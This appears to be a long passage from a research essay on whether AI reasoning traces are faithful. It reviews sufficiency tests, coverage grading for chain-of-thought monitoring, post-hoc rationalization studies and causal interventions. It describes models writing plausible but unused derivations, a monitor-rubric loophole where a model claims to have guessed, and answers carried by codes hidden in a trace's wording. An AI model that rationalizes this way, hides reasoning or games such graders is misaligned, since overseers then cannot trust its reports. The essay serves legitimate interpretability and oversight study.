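In Lu and colleagues' table, which model wrote the trace seems to matter much more than whether the reader is from the same family, once we subtract what each reader could do alone. At the 75% cut, Gemma-1B gained 19 points from Gemma traces and Llama-8B gained 16. From Llama traces, Gemma-1B gained 6 points and Llama-8B gained only 2, even though Llama-8B is from the same family as the writer. The table therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that belonging to the same family plays a decisive role.

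With the first quarter of a trace from either writer, Llama-8B did worse than it did alone. Another model's opening may commit a reader to an approach it can't carry through, so the reader's failure doesn't mean that the opening was useless to the model that wrote it.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, make the same point on a larger scale. They cut 84,396 traces from twelve reasoning models at many points and had two small models continue the partial traces. They then ranked the twelve models by how often the small models succeeded with their traces. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the twelve, at 81%, but ranked eleventh. Across the twelve, higher accuracy went with slightly worse transfer (a correlation of −0.39). Leaving out every partial trace that contained the answer changed the ranking only moderately, so copying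 the answer doesn't explain the ranking.

A strong model can skip steps that a weak reading model needs. The weak model may then fail to reach the answer from the trace, even if the strong model depended completely on the lines it wrote. Failure in a reading-model test is therefore poor evidence that the writer didn't use its trace.

### Training a model to answer from the trace alone

Instead of testing whether a trace is enough, researchers can train a model to write traces that are. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, let a model read the question and write a trace of limited length. They then took the question away, and the same model had to predict the answer from the trace. The reward was

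ln π(answer | trace) − ln π′(answer | trace′)

where π is the model in training, π′ is a frozen copy of the untrained model, and trace′ is what that copy wrote. The model earns more when its trace makes the correct answer more probable than the untrained model's trace does. A penalty for drifting away from ordinary text discourages it from inventing a private code.

One task was to add fifteen numbers. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B listed the numbers and gave a wrong total. After training, it wrote out a running sum, and its accuracy rose from 1% to 98%. On school word problems, accuracy rose from 20% to 57%, compared with 63% for a version that could still see the question when answering. Hiding the question reduced accuracy most on MMLU's exam questions, by 13 points.

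A model that answers this way has to get the answer from the trace, because it has no other information about the question at that point. This rules out a direct route from question to answer more firmly than any of the tests on ordinary models do. But the model could see the question when it wrote the trace, so it could have worked out the answer first and then written a trace that conveyed it. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the length limit and the penalty make it unlikely. They describe the trace as sufficient for the answer, not as a record of the model's internal computation.

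When they damaged the traces, accuracy fell by an average of 8.9 points more in models trained without the question than in models trained with it. Part of that gap arises because the second group could still read the question during the test. They also gave traces for the word problems to models from other families. As training went on, the traces became more useful to these models too, even to GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that could hardly decode a secret code. GPT-2's improvement is good evidence that the traces were in plain language. It is weaker evidence that GPT-2 followed the reasoning, because the last result in a running calculation is usually the answer, and GPT-2 could just copy it.

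### From the reader to the writer

In the best case for a reading-model test, the reader almost never gives y from the question alone or with a trace from another question, but nearly always gives it with this trace after the investigator removes the answer. The text, the question and this reader's abilities are then together enough to produce y. In NESS terms, the trace is a necessary element of a sufficient set. We could also find out which steps were necessary elements by deleting steps and testing the reader again.

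All of this is about the reader. The set includes the reader's abilities, and the writing model was never part of it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* puts the limit in general terms: sufficiency means that the relevant information is present in the trace, not that the model relied on it. Cheng and colleagues likewise say that their results are not evidence of faithful explanation. To get from the reader's success to a conclusion about how the writer reached y, one has to assume at least the following:

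- **The steps would also have been enough for the writer.** This is usually plausible when the writer is the stronger model. It could fail if the writer goes by something that the investigator removed. A model that follows the last line of its trace might ignore the steps from which the reader worked out the answer.
- **The writer used the same steps as the reader.** If a trace contains two routes, the reader may add 340 and 68 while the writer added 240 and 168.
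- **The writer's answer depended on the trace at all.** A sound post-hoc rationalization would pass the test just as easily.

The reader's behavior can't establish the third assumption, but a check on the writing model can support it, especially when the trace contains a mistake. Suppose the trace contains a1, a2 and the false correction "17 × 4 = 78", and both models answer 418. If the writer always answers 408 without a trace, the error in the text is the most likely source of its 418. If it also answers 418 without a trace, the reader's agreement gives us no reason to think that the writer got its answer from the text.

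## Can a sufficiency test be wrong about whether the reasoning was used?

Suppose a model has memorized that 17 × 24 = 408. Someone asks it for the product and tells it to show its work. It writes "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68", then answers 408 from memory without using either line. The toy reader can get 408 only from those two lines, so a sufficiency test with this reader gives the correct and complete derivation the top score, even though it didn't produce the model's answer.

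### One cause for both the trace and the answer

In the memorized case, the question triggers a hidden computation that produces 408. That computation causes both the answer and the trace, because the model writes steps that fit the number it already has. The trace doesn't cause the answer, as it would in the chain people usually picture, where the question leads to the trace and the trace leads to the answer. The trace and the answer agree because they have a common cause, like the Manchester hooters sounding and the London workers stopping work at five.

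A sufficiency test can't detect the missing arrow, because two models could write identical lines, one working from them and the other from memory. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) comes close to building this pair on purpose. The researchers trained one model on ordinary traces. They trained another on the same traces, but put the correct answer in the prompt and asked for plausible reasoning to support it. A reading model would do equally well with both sets of training traces, since the text is the same. (Revealing the answer gives the second model a way around its trace, though it doesn't prove that the model always takes it.)

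Some researchers generate such traces as training data. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) studies models that are given a question and its answer and must write reasoning that leads to that answer. Trying to suppress the answer's influence made the traces depend more on the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, cites a naturally occurring example from earlier research on the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model partly relied on something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When researchers asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Following that description does give 95. The model wrote the description afterwards, on request, so it isn't a reasoning trace, but a trace could be wrong in the same way.

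In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's answer depended on its trace or on the prompt by changing each while holding the other fixed. When adding long numbers, GPT-3.5 was right 78% of the time with its own traces, 76% when they put random digits in the traces, and 77% when they supplied perfect working. Accuracy fell to 23% when they left its trace unchanged but added a remark to the prompt suggesting a wrong answer. They concluded that on these sums the model was explaining its answers rather than reasoning its way to them.

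A backup could explain the null result with random digits, because it can keep a right answer right. The result with perfect working is better evidence, because the model still got 23% of the sums wrong when given every correct step, which a backup doesn't explain.

Bao and colleagues found this common-cause pattern in five of 24 combinations of model and task, and a clean chain in four. In ten, both the trace and the prompt affected the answer directly. The models date from 2023, and the categories depend on which effects reached statistical significance. Bao and colleagues think every case is some mixture of reasoning and explaining.

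More recently, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for the early answer inside the model. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, they read the activations of five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters just before each began its trace, and used them to predict which of two answers the model would give. On their measure, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The predictions scored at least 0.98 when the task was spotting anachronisms or judging social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 when it was logical deduction, where written reasoning improved accuracy the most.

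They then pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model was writing. The models often switched, and some made up facts to support the new answer. One wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. A reader who accepted that premise would reach the same wrong answer, so the trace would pass a sufficiency test. Other traces stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow, an error a good reader should catch. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) report similar results for a model's decision to call an external tool. They could sometimes predict the decision before the model had written any reasoning.

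A model that settles on an answer early may still use its trace. When Cox and colleagues removed the trace, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with a misleading one, more than half of the answers about anachronisms changed in every model. The trace could therefore affect answers even when the models didn't need it. If a trace agrees with an answer that the model has already settled on, both may contribute to the final answer, and a sufficiency test that counts the trace as used would then be correct.

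### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, find the same gap in a tool for looking inside models. A natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, has one part that turns a model's internal state, a long list of numbers, into a few fragments of English, and another that turns the English back into numbers. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals. A good score therefore means that the text contains enough information to recover much of the state, but the score doesn't measure whether the text is true.

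In their example, a state is described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first clause identifies the state and the second describes what it does. If the first clause is enough to rebuild the numbers, we could delete the second without affecting the score. If we instead replaced the second with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the new wording changed the rebuilt numbers. Finding out what the state does requires altering it and seeing how the model's behaviour changes.

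Šekrst and Geld support this with an experiment by Anthropic's researchers, who removed single claims from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims worsened it most. But removing false claims that were on topic worsened it more than removing unrelated false ones, so a false claim can help the reconstruction if it is on topic. The trends were noisy, and all of the claims were about the text the model had read, not about the model's own processing, where the argument matters most.

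The argument partly applies to traces, because a reading-model test also checks whether a reader can recover something from a text, in this case the answer. A reader can recover 95 from an explanation that describes carrying the one, even though Claude did the sum a different way.

A model reads its own trace as it writes, so the trace can be part of the process it seems to describe, whereas an autoencoder's description comes after the state and the model under study doesn't read it. The two halves of an autoencoder also train together and could learn a private code, which Anthropic's researchers discourage with a penalty like the one Viteri and colleagues used. A reading model that never trained with the writer has had no chance to learn such a code.

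Moreover, most lines of a derivation aren't about the model. "17 × 20 = 340" is true no matter who writes it or how they got 408. In the memorized case, our mistake is to infer from the written lines that the writer reached the answer this way. Šekrst and Geld's objection applies to that inference, and the derivation can still be sound.

They go too far when they discuss traces directly, claiming that an answer that survives cuts and planted errors didn't depend on the written steps. This overlooks the possibility that the model used those steps but had a backup way to reach the answer. Their requirement that a good check be independent of the explanation and able to refute it is more useful. A reading-model test fails the second condition because it can't refute the claim that the writer used its trace.

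### What a coverage grade can measure

Researchers can ask a second model to judge whether the trace is complete instead of having it solve the problem from the trace. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade traces from 0 to 4 on both legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the necessary reasoning is there).

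They define coverage in two ways that can differ a lot. In one place, the trace should contain all the reasoning "the model needed to produce its final output", and in the rubric, it should contain all the reasoning the user would have needed. In one of their examples, the task is to find the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. The trace "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 2 out of 4 because it leaves out the theorem and the squares. A student may need those steps, but a model that recognizes a 3-4-5 triangle needs none of them. A grader can work out what the student needs from the geometry, but has to rely on experiments on the model to know what the model needed.

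In another example, the model correctly derives 5 in its trace, then rejects it in favour of a made-up "Newton's law of triangles" that gives 2.92, but still answers 5. The trace still scores 4 out of 4 for coverage. That score makes sense for the paper's purpose, which is to find out whether a person looking for bad reasoning could find it in the text. It would be odd in a test of whether the model used its reasoning, because the last result in the trace contradicts the answer.

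Five reasoning models scored between 95% and 99% for coverage on a set of hard benchmarks. The scores fell when Emmons and colleagues deleted an important step or random paragraphs, so the grades do depend on the text. They say that coverage is distinct from faithfulness. To bring the two closer, they grade only correct answers, and only on tasks that they consider too hard to solve without writing. If a model fails without its trace, the trace must have contributed something. But they relied on the benchmarks' reputation for difficulty, which is weaker evidence than testing each model on each question without a trace.

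Also, questions that were hard enough to force the models of 2025 to reason in writing may not force newer models to. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's report from September 2026 that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete with no written reasoning "is greatly expanded". A high coverage grade on such questions would then be weaker evidence of where the answer came from.

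The rubric makes one exception. A trace gets full marks for coverage if the model writes that it picked a multiple-choice option at random, because such a trace accurately reports how the model chose. The grader can't check this, so a model could solve the problem internally, claim to have guessed, and still get full marks. Emmons and colleagues accept this loophole to avoid false alarms.

### Traces that help without being valid

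A sufficiency test can also fail a trace that the writer did use, for instance because the writer skipped steps that a weaker reader needs. The same could happen if a trace helped its writer without being a proper derivation.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, looked for such traces in artificial grade-school word problems, where a program can check every step. They trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on problems that take up to 15 operations. Some models learned from correct traces. Others learned from traces that belonged to different problems, or from traces in which the opening sentences had become a block of jumbled text. The models' accuracy was:

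| Traces used in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 (harder than in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 99% | 83% |
| First 10% of sentences jumbled | 100% | 99% | 84% |
| First 30% of sentences jumbled | 99% | 75% | 44% |
| Swapped between problems | 82% | 20% | 17% |
| No trace | 88% | 25% | 18% |

The model with swapped traces scored 82%, even though every trace it wrote belonged to some other problem. A model trained to answer with no trace scored 88%, so the swapped traces didn't help. Puduppully and colleagues call them "pure ritual". The model must have solved the problems internally. It got nearly all of those with up to four operations, 30% of those with eleven, and 20% of those with fifteen, where always answering zero would score about 15%. A sufficiency test would correctly fail these traces.

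The swapped traces are therefore more relevant to the false positive. If a model this small can solve four-operation problems internally, a similar model trained on correct traces might also solve them internally while writing a correct derivation beside its answer.

The jumbled traces are better candidates for a false negative. With the first 30% of sentences jumbled, the model solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for the model that wrote no trace. Its traces clearly helped, yet none passed the checker. However, the checker is stricter than a model reading the trace would be. The later sentences are intact, and the names and numbers from the earlier ones are still present, so a capable reader might recover the answer. The experiment shows that a useful trace can be an invalid derivation, but not that such a trace would be useless to another model.

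Conversely, even the model trained on correct traces wrote invalid ones for 32% of its correct answers at 23 operations. About half of those had no errors of form or arithmetic and failed only when the program compared them with the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity. For example, a step might add the number of manatees in each marsh when the problem calls for the number of salivary glands in each manatee, but if both are 21, the sum is still right. A reader would get the correct answer from such a trace, so a sufficiency test wouldn't reveal the mistake.

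Puduppully and colleagues caution that an invalid trace doesn't prove that the model did no useful reasoning internally, and they didn't measure whether any trace was a faithful record. They also say that results from small models trained on synthetic problems don't justify direct conclusions about the most capable systems.

### Using a text and reporting accurately

Most of the tests so far check whether the model used its trace, but people who read traces also want to know whether they are accurate. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) argues in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* that researchers often confuse the two. Experiments such as those by Lanham and colleagues test whether a model's answer depends on the trace alone. According to nostalgebraist, such dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for the trace to reflect how the model reasoned.

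A trace can correctly describe the reasoning behind an answer without causing the answer, because hidden reasoning can cause both. Suppose a model works out 340 and 68 internally, adds them to get 408, and only then writes the two lines of its trace. The lines didn't help produce 408, but they accurately describe how the model got it. On this view, we should expect this common-cause structure for easy questions, and it needn't involve any rationalization.

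It is also not sufficient, because the answer can depend on the text in ways a human reader wouldn't suspect. A model might write an argument that the answer is A because of B, while its choice of words carries a hidden message that the answer is A because of C. Its answer would then come entirely from the trace, but anyone who read the trace normally would be misled.

We may not even want a model to follow its trace. The post describes an imaginary psychology experiment in which a machine takes control of your voice. It makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then makes you start a sentence naming the most common language in Paris, and returns control just before the last word. If you finish with "French", you tell the truth, but the experimenter records you as unfaithful. A model that answers correctly by ignoring a mistake planted in its trace is likewise judged unfaithful.

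This limits the common-cause objection. Even if a trace didn't produce the answer, it may still accurately describe how the model reached it. But it is hard to know how often that happens. Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was wrong, even though the sum is very easy. An accurate transcript and a rationalization can also have exactly the same wording, so telling them apart takes evidence from inside the model.

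For 17 × 24, use and accuracy can combine in four ways:

| | The text is an accurate report | The text is an inaccurate report |
|---|---|---|
| The model used the text | It adds the 340 and 68 that it has written | It reads 408 from a code hidden in the wording of the derivation |
| The model didn't use the text | It works out 340 + 68 internally, then writes it down | It remembers 408, then writes a derivation |

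The toy reader could get 408 from the written lines in all four cases.

An accurate report can also leave things out. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, criticize a common test that plants a hint in the prompt and counts a trace as unfaithful if it doesn't mention a hint that affected the answer. They argue that this confuses an incomplete trace with an unfaithful one, since any short text has to omit much of what happens inside a model. In some of the models they studied, more than half of the traces that failed this test were faithful according to other measures. Barez and colleagues do require a faithful trace to disclose all the relevant causes of the answer, but not to match the internal computation step for step.

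The purpose of a trace determines whether it matters more that the model used it or that it is accurate. For someone monitoring a model for plans to cheat, an accurate trace is enough, even if the model didn't use it. Someone who wants to correct the model by editing its reasoning needs the model to use the trace, because otherwise the edits wouldn't change the answer.

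## How can a step that was used be told apart from an unused backup?

Two toy readers of the five-step trace for 17 × 24 both answer 408. The first adds the first complete pair of partial products it finds and ignores the rest, so the b steps are an unused backup (preemption). The second adds every complete pair and compares the totals before answering, so it has used all four calculations (overdetermination).

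Deleting steps can't tell these readers apart. Both answer 408 from any set of steps that contains a complete pair, and neither can answer from any other set, so even testing all 32 sets would give identical results. A NESS test based on those results wrongly counts the b steps as used when the reader stopped early.

### What happens when the routes disagree

Changing a1 to "17 × 20 = 350" makes the routes give different totals, 418 and 408. The reader that stops early answers 418. Depending on its rule for mismatches, the comparing reader may report the mismatch, refuse to answer, or use the later total and answer 408. Any of these responses distinguishes it from the reader that stops early, but an answer of 408 doesn't distinguish it from a third reader that only ever adds the last complete pair.

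If the comparing reader goes with the earlier total when the totals differ, it answers 418, and no other planted error will distinguish it from the reader that stops early, because both always give the total of the first complete pair, whatever the text contains. Similarly, someone who wears two watches and trusts the left one whenever they differ will always report the left watch's time, whether or not she looked at the right one.

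A conflict therefore shows which route the reader follows when the two disagree, but not which route it used when they agreed. For example, a reader could take its answer from the second total when the totals match and from the first when they don't.

### The events between the text and the answer

In the case of the woman who was poisoned and then shot, the NESS test excludes the poison because it never took effect, and finding that out required a pathologist. The corresponding events for the two readers are the sums. Both readers answer if they have done at least one sum, but they differ in when they do the second:

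- early stopper: second sum = (b1 and b2) and not (first sum)
- comparer: second sum = b1 and b2

The early stopper's equation has the same form as the one for the supervisor who shoots only if the trainee doesn't. Given the full trace, the early stopper never computes the second sum, so no chain of causes leads from b1 and b2 to the answer. The comparer does compute the second sum, which is enough for an answer by itself, so b1 and b2 are causes. Both cases start from the same five lines, so only the intermediate events distinguish preemption in the early stopper from overdetermination in the comparer.

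These equations treat a sum as either done or not done. If we also allow for wrong totals, a comparer that picks the first total whenever the two differ would answer 408 whatever the second total was, so by this stricter test, the second sum contributed nothing. People can reasonably disagree about whether a reader "used" a check that could never overrule the first result.

A trace doesn't record which calculations the model did while reading it, so evidence that a written step was used has to come from inside the model. Researchers can look for a chain in which the model reads the step, computes an intermediate result, reaches an answer and outputs it. The model may also have a hidden route from the question to the answer that bypasses the trace.

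### When does the answer stop changing?

If a model settles on 408 after a2, the b steps come too late to have produced that decision. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for when models settle on an answer by interrupting them after every sentence and making them answer, ignoring changes that lasted only a few sentences. Averaged over four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, changed its answer in only 32% of cases and wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change.

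The average combines tasks with very different results. When the model had to choose a software tool, its answer changed about 1% of the time. On mathematics problems with numerical answers, it changed 76% of the time, although about half of the reasoning came after the last change.

This is the early-answering test again, which shows only when the answer first becomes available. Both toy readers would seem to decide after a2, so the experiment can't fully support the phrase "decide early" in the title.

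Datta and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, to predict whether the current answer would be the final one. Stopping when the probe was confident saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. The internal state evidently contains information about whether the answer will change. But a probe can succeed with any information that correlates with the outcome, such as how easy the question is, even if the model doesn't use it to choose its answer.

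*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, from May 2026, tracks a model's answer as it forms, without interrupting the model. It uses the logit lens, which converts an internal state partway through the network into probabilities for the next word. The researchers counted a model as committed when this reading gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3. At each step, they also checked whether the model had written the answer in its trace yet. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the two measures agreed on 62% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches, the reading barely changed from one step to the next, and the researchers concluded that the model had already decided and was only continuing to write.

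Their definition would also cover steps that don't fit that conclusion. A step qualifies whenever the reading is flat and disagrees with the text, even if the reading stays near zero after the trace has stated the answer. This may be common, because about 85% of these events came from traces in which the reading had not reached the answer at least two steps before the text did. The reading stayed above the threshold throughout in the 1,704 steps that the researchers examined more closely, but more than 100,000 steps qualified.

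The reading can also miss what a model has worked out. In one trace, the model uses a standard inequality to show that a product is at least 16, but the reading for 16 stays at zero. The reading jumps to one only at the next step, where the model writes that the minimum is 16. In cases like this, the reading may track whether the model is about to write the answer rather than whether it has found the answer.

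To check whether the reading matters to the output, the researchers removed the component of the internal state that corresponds to the answer. With a 32-billion-parameter model on 20 planning problems, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases. On science questions, the effect was close to zero for most models. The researchers tried several strengths of removal and reported the most effective one. At high strengths, some outputs endlessly repeated a fragment of the answer, so part of the effect is probably due to damage to the model rather than the loss of a decision.

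Even a perfect reading would leave the question of preemption open. Once the woman has been shot, the poison can't kill her. A model's early decision isn't final in that way, because the model can still draw on any part of the trace when it produces its answer. The comparer also has 408 after a2 and still has it after checking the b steps, so we should expect a stable answer from both readers.

### Do the same internal features drive both answers?

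Another approach compares a model that answers at once with the same model answering after a trace. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an internal state into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognizable concept. Their procedure, published in September, has four steps:

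1. Record which features are active when the model answers without a trace.
2. Record which are active when it answers after its trace.
3. Find the features that are active both times.
4. Remove those shared features from the run without a trace, and measure how much less probable the answer becomes.

The researchers tested five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, using only questions that a model answered the same way with and without a trace. Removing the features active in both runs made the answer much less probable, while removing the same number of features active in only one run had almost no effect. The shared features also mattered when removed from the run with the trace, and keeping only these features was largely enough to recover the answer.

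These controls are good evidence that the shared features drive the answer. Wang and colleagues go further and treat a large drop as evidence that the trace is faithful. But the experiment covers only the path from the internal state to the answer, so it doesn't show that a written step produced the features.

Suppose a model recalls that 17 × 24 = 408 with or without a written trace. The features it uses to recall the answer are active in both runs, and removing them makes the answer less probable, so the trace gets a high score even though the model never used it. Now suppose the model recalls 408 when it has no trace but adds 340 and 68 when it has one. The two runs may share few important features, in which case the trace gets a low score even though the model used it.

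In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein copied features from a run with step-by-step prompting into a run without it. This raised the probability of the correct answer in a 2.8-billion-parameter model but had no reliable effect in a 70-million-parameter model. This is an internal sufficiency test, but the step-by-step prompt consisted of worked solutions to three other problems, so the copied features seem to reflect those examples rather than reasoning the model wrote for the problem at hand.

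They also trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of run, so a feature in one may not match the feature with the same number in the other. Wang and colleagues avoid this by using one autoencoder for both kinds of run.

### Making a model follow or disregard a step

Zhao and colleagues tested the link from a written step to the answer by changing how strongly a model responds to the step without changing the step's text. They scored steps with the True-Thinking Score, which averages a step's necessity and sufficiency effects. At one layer of the network, they averaged the internal states for steps that scored at least 0.9 and subtracted the average for steps that scored 0. Adding this difference to a step's internal states should make the model engage with the step, and subtracting it should make the model disregard the step.

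For the engagement test, they chose problems that the model solved despite an error planted in one step. If steering made the answer wrong, they took this to mean that the model had started to follow the faulty step. For the disengagement test, they chose problems where the planted error had led to a wrong answer and checked whether steering restored the right one. As a control, they made random changes of the same size. The table shows how often the answer flipped, using the best layer for each method:

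| Model and problems | Engage, steered | Engage, random | Disregard, steered | Disregard, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, AMC | 55% | 4% | 56% | 27% |
| Qwen-7B, MATH | 50% | 2% | 69% | 30% |
| Llama-8B, MATH | 14% | 5% | 54% | 48% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME | 39% | 7% | 91% | 77% |

Steering derived from AMC problems alone also worked on the other two sets. The engagement results are more convincing than the disregard results, because random changes rarely had the same effect as steering. For Llama and Nemotron, a random change was nearly as effective as steering at making the model disregard a step. That makes sense, since almost any disturbance can spoil the information in a faulty step.

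When the model ignored a low-scoring self-check after its earlier figures were damaged, steering it towards the check also recovered the right answer in up to 51% of cases. Where this worked, the check was an unused backup, because it contained enough to correct the answer but the model didn't use it until the researchers intervened.

The engagement test counts any change from a right answer to a wrong one, even if the planted error doesn't lead to that wrong answer, so it also counts cases where steering merely confused the model. The steering may also signal "this is the result" instead of "use this step". A step can score 0.9 only if changing its numbers nearly always changes the answer, even when all the earlier steps are intact, and lines that state the result are the most likely to meet that standard.

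These experiments show that researchers can strengthen or weaken a link, but they don't show how strong it was in the original run. Making the toy readers ignore the b steps has the same effect as deleting them, and both readers still answer 408. Attention might be a better clue to what happened in the original run, though a model can attend to a line without that line affecting its answer. Steering towards a step raised the model's attention to it by 193% on average, and steering away lowered it by 32%.

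### Erasing what a step states from the model's weights

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, tested whether a model's answer depended on the knowledge in a reasoning step even when the step wasn't written out. They chose one sentence from a reasoning trace and briefly retrained the model to make that sentence's content less probable, changing only the weights thought to store facts. Then they asked the question again without a trace. If the answer changed, they concluded that the model had relied on the knowledge in that sentence.

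They did this for every sentence in traces from four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on four sets of multiple-choice questions about science, sport and general knowledge. Depending on the model and question set, 22% to 71% of traces had at least one sentence whose erasure changed the answer. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, erasing sentences changed the answer more often than planting a mistake in the text did. The models kept their general abilities, with exam scores falling by at most a few tenths of a point.

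Some of the changed answers will be side effects. After each erasure, Tutek and colleagues also asked the model 20 other questions from the same set, and between 0.5% and 5.2% of those answers changed, depending on the model and the set. A trace has about five sentences and counts as faithful if erasing any one of them changes the answer. At 5.2% per sentence, side effects alone could make about 23% of traces count as faithful, compared with the 45% that did for that model and set. For Llama-8B on one of the science sets, the same calculation gives 8%, compared with 40% observed.

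Erasure can expose a rationalization that a sufficiency test would miss. If a model has memorized the answer 408, erasing "17 × 20 = 340" shouldn't affect its answer, so the derivation correctly fails the test. But the model answers without a trace in this test, so no written step can influence the result. A positive result therefore shows that the trace states something the model relies on when it answers directly, not that the model read and used its own sentence.

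Backups can distort the results of this test too. Tutek and colleagues point out that a model may have several valid ways to reach an answer, so erasing one may change nothing. They therefore treat their figures as a lower bound on faithfulness. They chose questions about facts because facts are easier to erase than arithmetic, so the method would be hard to apply to the multiplication.

### Holding the second sum fixed

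Even if one of these methods shows that a step affects an internal state and another shows that the state affects the answer, the step may not have affected the answer. Mueller explains why with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, so he ducks, and because he ducks, he lives. Both links hold, but the boulder didn't save his life, since he would have lived if it had never moved. Likewise, a step might change one aspect of an internal state while the answer depends on another. Researchers therefore have to test the whole path from step to answer in the same run.

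Switching off one event inside the model isn't enough to tell a used step from a backup either. If we block the early stopper's first sum, it moves on to the b steps and answers 408. If we block the comparer's first sum, it still has the second. Backups make ablation unreliable in real networks in the same way, because some parts take over when others fail. Chen and colleagues note that this self-repair makes it harder to trace causes.

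Halpern's later rule suggests a better experiment, because it tests a suspected cause while holding other facts as they actually were. Dyrkolbotn justifies holding them fixed as a way to keep the imagined case close to the real one. Here the fact to hold fixed is whether the second sum happened:

| Change to the original run | Early stopper | Comparer |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a1 | 408 | 408 |
| Block the first sum | 408 | 408 |
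| Delete a1 and hold the second sum as it was | no answer | 408 |

The early stopper never computed the second sum, so holding that fact fixed keeps the backup from starting. The comparer did compute it, so it still has its 408. In a real model, researchers could record the internal states from the original run, replace a1 with filler of the same length, and copy back the states that would carry the second sum. They would also need to do the reverse, replacing b1 and holding the first sum fixed, to rule out a reader that used only the b steps.

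Those states are hard to find. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes redundancy as ubiquitous in biological and artificial neural networks, so a model may be able to compute the second sum in several places. If the researchers miss one, the backup can still start, and an early stopper will look like a comparer. If they overwrite too much, they may destroy the model's ability to answer, and a comparer will look like an early stopper. They can check for this second error by copying the same states back while leaving a1 in place, which should still give 408. The first error is harder to rule out because they would need to know every place where the model could have done the sum.
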